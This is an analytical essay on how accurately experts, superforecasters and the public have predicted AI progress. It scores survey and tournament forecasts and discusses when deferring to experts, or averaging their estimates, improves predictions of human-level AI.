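Some evidence suggests that knowledge mattered too. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) compared the tournament's forecasts for MATH and MMLU with later information. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. But in July 2022, around the time those forecasts were due, a model called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. The AI specialists' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time. Keeping up with such results is a real but modest benefit of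 expertise, since an outsider can do it by reading the news.

In 2023, Steinhardt couldn't yet score the forecasts for 2024, so he used the current forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as a stand-in for the outcome. A result should exceed a forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the AI specialists' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. He ranked the specialists above the superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd above both. Since anyone can join Metaculus, its crowd isn't clearly expert or lay.

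He also noticed that experts had seemed worse than other forecasters the year before, when he was relying on hallway conversations. He suspected that the tournament's formal questions and small reward had made them think harder. Many entries in the 2012 dataset are remarks from interviews or books, which are more like hallway conversation than tournament forecasts. The experts' entries may therefore be a poor guide to how well they could predict with some effort.

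Combining forecasts mattered more for accuracy than who made them. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, an improvement more than five times as large as the gap between experts and non-experts. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored the formulas, but the result still reflects poorly on both groups.

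### Where the panel's forecasts stand

Some forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel can now be checked. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared some of them with events in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, though not by much. Someone who assumed that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

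Todd's examples show how large some of the misses were. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

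The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, OpenAI began work on these problems on 1 September 2026 and had solved Navier–Stokes by the end of the month. The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

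Todd's comparison has two weaknesses. He compares central forecasts with outcomes but doesn't calculate a score, so it is hard to say how much better the experts did. He also judged several forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when AI could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that looked too high still had two months to come true. The fifteen failed predictions had the opposite problem, because only people who expected AI too soon could be proven wrong. Judging early can't explain the benchmark results, which AI reached far ahead of time, but it makes a list of early surprises look more one-sided than the full set of questions might.

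Which group is most accurate also varies. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3.0 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. All three medians were probably too low again, with the superforecasters slightly closer than the experts this time.

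Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters had started lower than the experts and so had further to catch up, but the public had started lowest and barely moved.

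### The 2016 researchers, scored

The longest record of expert forecasts about AI milestones comes from a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. They asked 352 AI researchers about 32 achievements, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. For each one, researchers could name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

One scoring of these forecasts, from 2023, gives them a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

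Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.5², or 0.25, so a score of 0.21 looks only slightly better.

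That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because they couldn't answer 50% to everything. They had to commit themselves to dates for 10% and 90% as well, and such forecasts cost more if the dates are worthless. With equal numbers of each kind, and outcomes no more predictable than coin flips, the expected score is

(0.41 + 0.25 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.36

If the probabilities were exactly right, so that 10% of the events in the first group happened, 50% in the second and 90% in the third, the expected score would be

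(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.14

The researchers scored 0.21, which is about two thirds of the way from worthless to perfectly calibrated. The exact position depends on the mix of forecasts that had come due, but the researchers clearly knew something. The same scoring was also used to test whether their predictions were too early or too late overall. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had predicted that every milestone would take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had divided every predicted wait by 1.5.

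Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Through a Glass Darkly* by grading each milestone himself. He found that the median researcher had been too early on six and too late on six. He judged, for example, that AI wrote a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had expected.

In 2023, Alexander graded the 2022 edition of the survey, and the researchers did much worse. Nine milestones had come earlier than the median prediction. None could have come later yet, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024. Still, for eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of arrival that early. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. The survey's judges decided that ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed,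 when the median predictions were between four and ten years away.

Alexander suspects that many researchers gave a waiting time that sounded reasonable, and that the 2016 group happened to be asked at the right moment. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if researchers had kept to their dates, like the experts in the worked example, and the six expected if they had repeated the same waiting times, like someone who always says "twenty years".

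The 2016 group's balanced record has not lasted in mathematics. Their median date for AI proving theorems fit for top math journals was 2066. The 2022 group's median was 2037, the largest change for any milestone, but this was still about eleven years too late.

None of this shows that researchers predicted more accurately than outsiders. Alexander doubts that most journalists or technology executives would have predicted AI essays for 2023, and he may be right, but nobody asked them the 32 questions in 2016. The scores show that experts had some skill over a few years, but that it was unreliable.

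### From milestones to human-level AI

Even forecasters who are right about next year's benchmarks may be no better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In the tournament, the institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks, including those from AI. Risk estimates are not timelines, but if short-term accuracy came from a better understanding of where AI is heading, one might have expected the more accurate participants to favour one side of the debate about AI risk.

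Epoch AI's analysis of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 is more directly relevant to timeline predictions. Most of the participants had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, including 40% on FrontierMath against a result of 40.7%, too low on two, and somewhat too high on one. Participants also expected leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. People with short and long timelines were about equally accurate.

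That result makes sense if people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. One person may expect a model to score 90% on a programming test and conclude that programmers will soon be redundant. Another may expect the same score but think it has little to do with the messy work of a real company. Their predictions about the test would be equally accurate, but their predictions about human-level AI could still be decades apart.

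Early results are also a biased sample, because they mostly concern the abilities that improve fastest, while a strict definition of human-level AI depends on the slowest. The 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but it still hadn't when Alexander graded their predictions, though by then it was writing essays and code. The order in which researchers in the 2022 survey expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, and predicting which ability will come last is even harder than predicting which will come next.

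The researchers' long-range answers were inconsistent even when their short-range ones were good. In 2016, their median date for machines that can do every task was 2061, but their median for every occupation was 2138, 77 years later. If both happen at the same time, at least one of those dates is wrong by more than 38 years.

Still, the direction of forecasters' errors may carry over to their dates for human-level AI better than their accuracy ranking does. Since 2022, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public have all tended to underestimate AI on benchmarks and in mathematics. If the same caution shaped their dates for human-level AI, those dates are probably too late as well. This inference is stronger for definitions based on test performance than for those that require AI to take over most jobs, since forecasters who expected little change in GDP and employment by 2026 have so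 far been right.

A more direct test is due in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83, both terrible. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, putting the superforecasters ahead by less than a hundredth of a point.

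## Why the groups might agree, and how far to defer to experts

Experts and outsiders could come to expect human-level AI in the same year for several reasons, some of which don't count against the experts at all. So even if a large survey that labeled both groups correctly found such agreement, it wouldn't show that experts know no more than anyone else. AI Impacts called this kind of similarity weak evidence against expertise, and possibly no evidence at all if laypeople get their information from experts.

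### How two groups could reach the same date

The explanation least flattering to experts is that they have no useful information about dates. A researcher may know how to train a model and why earlier approaches failed, yet have no idea whether human-level AI is ten years away or eighty. If so, experts' predictions should prove no more accurate than outsiders', and researchers with thirty years of experience should do no better than those with three. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why the groups agree, because two uninformed groups could still guess differently if one were more optimistic about technology. Something else must lead them to the same guess.

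Outsiders may repeat what experts say. Their predicted dates would then follow the experts' dates with some delay, and people who never read about AI would give different ones. Experts and outsiders would again be equally accurate, but both might be very accurate.

In the 2012 LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, a commenter suggested that non-experts might be taking their cue from experts, and said one would hope they were. Someone replied that predictors "very rarely quote or reference each other", that Kurzweil was one of the few people others quoted, and that many predictions looked like individual guesses. The next commenter had compiled forecasts of the 2012 election. Those forecasters had all been reading one another's blogs, but anyone who saw only their predictions would have thought they worked independently. A lack of citations is therefore poor evidence that non-experts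 made their predictions independently.

The later surveys give only limited support to the idea that non-experts copy experts. Walsh's readers expected AI 22 years earlier than the AI authors he surveyed, so they weren't repeating the typical researcher's prediction. But their predictions almost matched those of AGI researchers polled a few years earlier, and people who follow AI in the news may pick up dates from the researchers journalists like to quote.

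Both groups may also use the same rule of thumb. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how people answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. When told that a student named Julie read fluently at age four, most people immediately think of a final university grade that is about as impressive, although early reading is a weak predictor of university grades. Someone asked to predict when human-level AI will arrive may similarly answer an easier question, such as how far off it feels. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices.

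A rule of thumb like this gives a fixed waiting time, so the predicted date should move a year later every year. The cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead fits this. But the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while a fixed waiting time would have moved it one year later. A shared rule of thumb is probably part of the explanation, at least for casual remarks, but not all of it.

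Finally, both groups may be reading the same public evidence, such as charts of computing power. Experts would then have no advantage, but their predictions could still be well founded.

A single comparison can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to question the same people every year and show half of the non-experts a summary of expert opinion. If non-experts already repeat experts, the summary should barely change their predictions. If everyone habitually predicts that AI is about the same number of years away, people who don't see the summary should predict a date about a year later each time.

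### When experts judge well

There are reasons to doubt experts' dates that don't depend on comparing them with anyone. Psychologists have studied which tasks experts do well, and Armstrong and colleagues drew on a list that James Shanteau published in 1992. They thought that predicting AI had nearly all the features of a task that experts do badly. The left column below gives some of Shanteau's conditions, and the right column applies them to timeline predictions:

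| Experts tend to do well when | Predicting human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They get feedback | The outcome usually comes decades later |
| The task repeats | Human-level AI arrives once |
| They agree on what they are judging | They define human-level AI differently |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They rely heavily on judgement |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can do so to some extent, with a model |
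| People expect some errors | People do expect them |

Armstrong and colleagues thought that only the last condition clearly favoured the experts. They considered feedback especially important, and wrote that expert performance drops steeply when feedback is late or missing. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when people get immediate and accurate feedback on a predictable task.

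Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view, though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when a situation contains reliable cues and they get enough practice to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Sick infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock traders get plenty of practice too, but if public information could reliably predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it.

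Shanteau divides whole professions in this way. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters showed real expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail.

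An AI researcher's expertise is probably fractionated as well. Someone who trains models learns within days or weeks whether an idea worked, and can test hundreds of ideas this way. But they might make one prediction about human-level AI at thirty and not learn until sixty whether it was right, and nothing in their daily work corrects a bad sense of how long it will take to build.

Confidence also doesn't show which kind of judgement someone is making. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away.

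This is a good argument for distrusting experts' predicted dates, but it has limits. AI Impacts accepted that AI looked like a field where experts predict badly, but had not investigated how badly. Conditions have also improved since 2012, because forecasters can now check predictions about benchmarks within months. And the argument also applies to outsiders, who get no more feedback about human-level AI than researchers do. Armstrong and colleagues saw no reason to trust outsiders' judgement either.

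### Tetlock's specialists and newspaper readers

The best-known comparison of experts with informed outsiders comes from politics. Over two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked hundreds of political experts for predictions. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Menand's review that year, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that knowledge reaches diminishing returns "disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think distinguished specialists read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

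The outsiders who matched the specialists were sophisticated professionals working outside their own field, according to a summary of the book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, though Kahneman and Klein call them "untrained readers of newspapers". Specialists did beat university undergraduates, so knowledge helped up to a point, after which more of it hardly improved the forecasts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, too, some outsiders matched the specialists and others did much worse.

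Kahneman and Klein argue that if specialists consistently do no better than novices at long-term political forecasting, the reason is probably that large-scale history is too complex to forecast. Their example is that chance at conception decided whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao would be boys or girls. If all three had been girls, twentieth-century history would have taken another course, and nobody can say which.

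The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find "dumb", and so had tested them mainly where they disagree. In another Econlib post (2007), he wrote that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, Tetlock's name for random guessing. Caplan's point is a fair defence of economists on subjects where they agree, but it doesn't help much with AI timelines, because the date of human-level AI is the kind of controversial question on which Tetlock's experts did badly.

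Tetlock's later work suggests that "impossible" is a little too strong. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he says the research on superforecasters showed it was possible to find and cultivate forecasting talent. But the tournaments that identified superforecasters mostly used questions about the near future, on which forecasters do get feedback.

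### What one null result is worth

Tetlock's findings and the lack of feedback both make it plausible that experts have little to add about dates. A null result from the 2012 dataset would have made it only slightly more plausible.

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that experts have no useful information, and that if they do have some, it would put their average date 10 years away from the non-experts'. A test at the usual 5% level would find no significant difference 95% of the time if experts knew nothing. But with so few predictions, it would also find none about 60% of the time if the 10-year gap were real. After a null result, the probability that experts know nothing is

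(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61

so the belief rises only from 50% to 61%. Someone who started at 20% would end at 28%.

This assumes that the labels are correct. With the illustrative labelling errors used earlier, the chance of missing a 10-year gap rises from 60% to 83%, and the belief reaches only 53%. The table shows where someone who started at 50% would end up after a null result, depending on how large a gap they think expertise would produce:

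| Gap that expertise would produce | Correct labels | Labels partly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 52% | 51% |
| 10 years | 61% | 53% |
| 15 years | 77% | 59% |
| 20 years | 92% | 67% |

A null result with correct labels would have been strong evidence against expertise only for someone who was sure that expertise creates a gap of about 20 years. There seems to be little reason to be sure of that, because outsiders may repeat what experts say, which would leave no gap however much the experts know. If real expertise is equally likely to produce no gap or a 10-year gap, the probability of a null result given real expertise is halfway between 0.95 (no gap) and 0.60 (a 10-year gap), or about 0.78. A null result would then raise the belief that the experts have no real expertise from 50% to just 55%.

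### Ignoring the experts

A reader of Armstrong's first analysis in 2012 pointed out that people who distrust experts usually substitute their own predictions without noticing, and that nobody has tested the mental process behind those predictions. This is a problem for anyone who takes the argument about feedback as a reason to ignore experts altogether.

The objection seems right to me. Everyone who plans for the future acts on some expectation about AI, even if only that nothing much will happen in the next twenty years. Non-experts form theirs with as little feedback as experts get, and usually with less knowledge. Ignoring experts makes sense only for someone who has a better source, and evidence that experts predict badly doesn't provide one.

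Armstrong and colleagues suggest that readers judge a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it, or imagine that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. A non-expert has no special insight to make up for a weak step in the argument, so the prediction is only as good as the reasons given. Readers who find it more convincing when they imagine Buffett making it are responding to his name rather than to those reasons.

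### Choosing which experts to believe

Deferring to experts is hard when they disagree by decades. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people assess them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

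Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that no job or qualification makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. By transformative AI, he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In *AI Timelines*, he points out that the question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and that no academic field is devoted to it. He compares it to predicting who will win an election, which is different from studying how governments work.

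Karnofsky didn't think people should wait for a field to form. If transformative AI might come soon, waiting for hundreds of specialists to reach a consensus could use up the time available to prepare. He estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a later critique, judged these estimates reasonable given the technical reports behind them, and found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. That is some reassurance about his numbers, but it doesn't make AI forecasting an established field. Karnofsky had no regular expert panels to draw on in 2021. They exist now, but 80,000 Hours still finds that the available groups of experts each have different weaknesses.

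Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The same caution applies to the leaders of AI companies. Karnofsky thinks relying only on AI researchers to forecast AI would be like relying on solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change.

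Counting how many experts agree works only if they think independently. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of predicting AI by 2040 if it will arrive by then, and a 40% chance if it won't. Hearing this prediction from one expert should multiply the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Hearing it from ten experts who reached it independently should multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if nine of the ten simply follow the other one, the odds should still be multiplied by only 1.5. Goldman proves that, in general, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The futurists who shared mailing lists should therefore count as fewer independent sources than there are futurists.

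A layperson who can't follow the technical arguments can still see who answers objections and who avoids them. Goldman considers this a legitimate sign of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can fake the quickness and polish that often go with it.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001, an ordinary person couldn't check a claim that an eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to. Someone who is repeatedly right about such claims must know something. Forecasts of human-level AI, by contrast, can't be clearly checked until they are no longer needed. Benchmark forecasts can be scored much sooner, but skill at them has so far given little indication of whose long-range dates to believe.

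These tests can also lead people to trust the wrong side. Armstrong and colleagues thought that by all reasonable measures the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference should have been more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI. The scientists had built computers and founded information theory, and they divided the problem sensibly into parts. Yet they expected significant progress in one summer on problems that took decades, while Dreyfus correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism about AI at the time would fade. One famous case doesn't refute Goldman's tests, since people tend to forget the outsiders who were confidently wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on reputation alone.

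Goldman's method is for laypeople to judge the experts instead of the question. The more recent *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he and his successors chose this method because experts' training gives them a significant edge, so laypeople are unlikely to succeed in settling the issue themselves. That premise is only partly true for AI timelines, because training gives researchers a large edge in judging what AI systems can do, but it is doubtful that it helps them predict when human-level AI will arrive.

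### When averaging helps

If there is no good way to choose between experts, or between experts and outsiders, one can average them. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert's estimate and an outsider's are equally noisy, each with errors that have a standard deviation of 26 years. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the standard deviation of the average's error is

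26 × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If the errors are independent (*r* = 0), the average has an error of 18 years, which is a useful improvement. With a correlation of 0.9 the error is 25 years, so averaging barely reduces it. Adding more estimates doesn't solve this, because even the average of a hundred estimates whose errors all correlate at 0.9 has an error of nearly 25 years.

Why the groups agree affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If non-experts repeat what experts say, or both groups use the same rule of thumb, their errors will be highly correlated and the second group's predictions will add little information. If the groups reached the same date independently, their agreement is some evidence for that date.

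When people's predictions differ by decades, they must be making many separate mistakes, which averaging can cancel. If their errors had a standard deviation of 26 years and a correlation of 0.9, they would mostly be wrong together, and their dates would have a standard deviation of only about 8 years. This is why AI Impacts thought that the predictions as a whole might be informative even though many individual ones must be off by decades. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as predicting dates 20 years too late, and that kind of error doesn't show up as disagreement.

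A plain average can also give poor estimates too much influence. If an expert's and an outsider's errors are independent, averaging their estimates is less accurate than using the expert's alone when the outsider's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large. Giving the outsider less weight would then be better, though nobody knows the right weights for timelines.

### Models and their assumptions

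Good evidence from other fields supports Armstrong and colleagues' preference for models over experts' unaided judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review in which the psychologist Paul Meehl looked at about 20 studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

A later experiment helps explain why. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight that clinician gave each score, then used the formulas to diagnose new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge, but they applied the same weights every time, while people judge the same case differently on different days.

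Timeline models can't fully share this advantage. Clinicians see hundreds of patients with known diagnoses, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to test a formula against. In a simple model, AI arrives once computers reach a certain power, and computing power doubles every two years. If the required power is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the date is uncertain by about 20 years. Armstrong and colleagues note that such a model still relies on an expert's opinion that the chosen amount of computing power would be enough.

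Karnofsky's summary shows how much the choice of forecasting model matters. One report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain, and Karnofsky took from it about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Another used only basic facts, such as how long people had been trying and how much they had invested, and its central estimate of the same chance was 20%. Both reports are explicit and carefully argued, but readers still have to decide which assumptions to believe.

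A model is useful mainly because it divides the question into parts, some of which people can judge well. A chip engineer knows how fast hardware is improving, an AI researcher can say what current systems fail at, and an economist can study how quickly companies adopt new tools. Each gets feedback on their part of the problem, though nobody gets feedback on the final date. I'd defer to experts a good deal on such parts, and much less when they name a year.

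### Widening the range

The date remains very uncertain whatever the method, and averaging can hide this. Suppose one expert expects human-level AI around 2035 and another around 2065, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Treating the two dates as independent measurements of the same thing gives 2050, with a standard deviation of only 7 years. This estimate is narrower than either expert's and centers on a year that both consider fairly unlikely. It also implies only a 2% chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2036, which the first expert considers more likely than not.

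Averaging the experts' probabilities is better than averaging their dates. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the average date is still 2050, but the standard deviation is 18 years and the chance of AI before 2036 is 27%. A wider range should come from this kind of averaging, which puts more probability on both early and late dates. 80,000 Hours does something similar informally by giving some weight to every group of forecasters. It compares the situation to a flight on which 30% of experts say the plane will explode, which no sensible person would board even though the other 70% disagree. Someone who averaged the probabilities in the example would plan for 2035 as well as 2050, rather than for 2050 alone.
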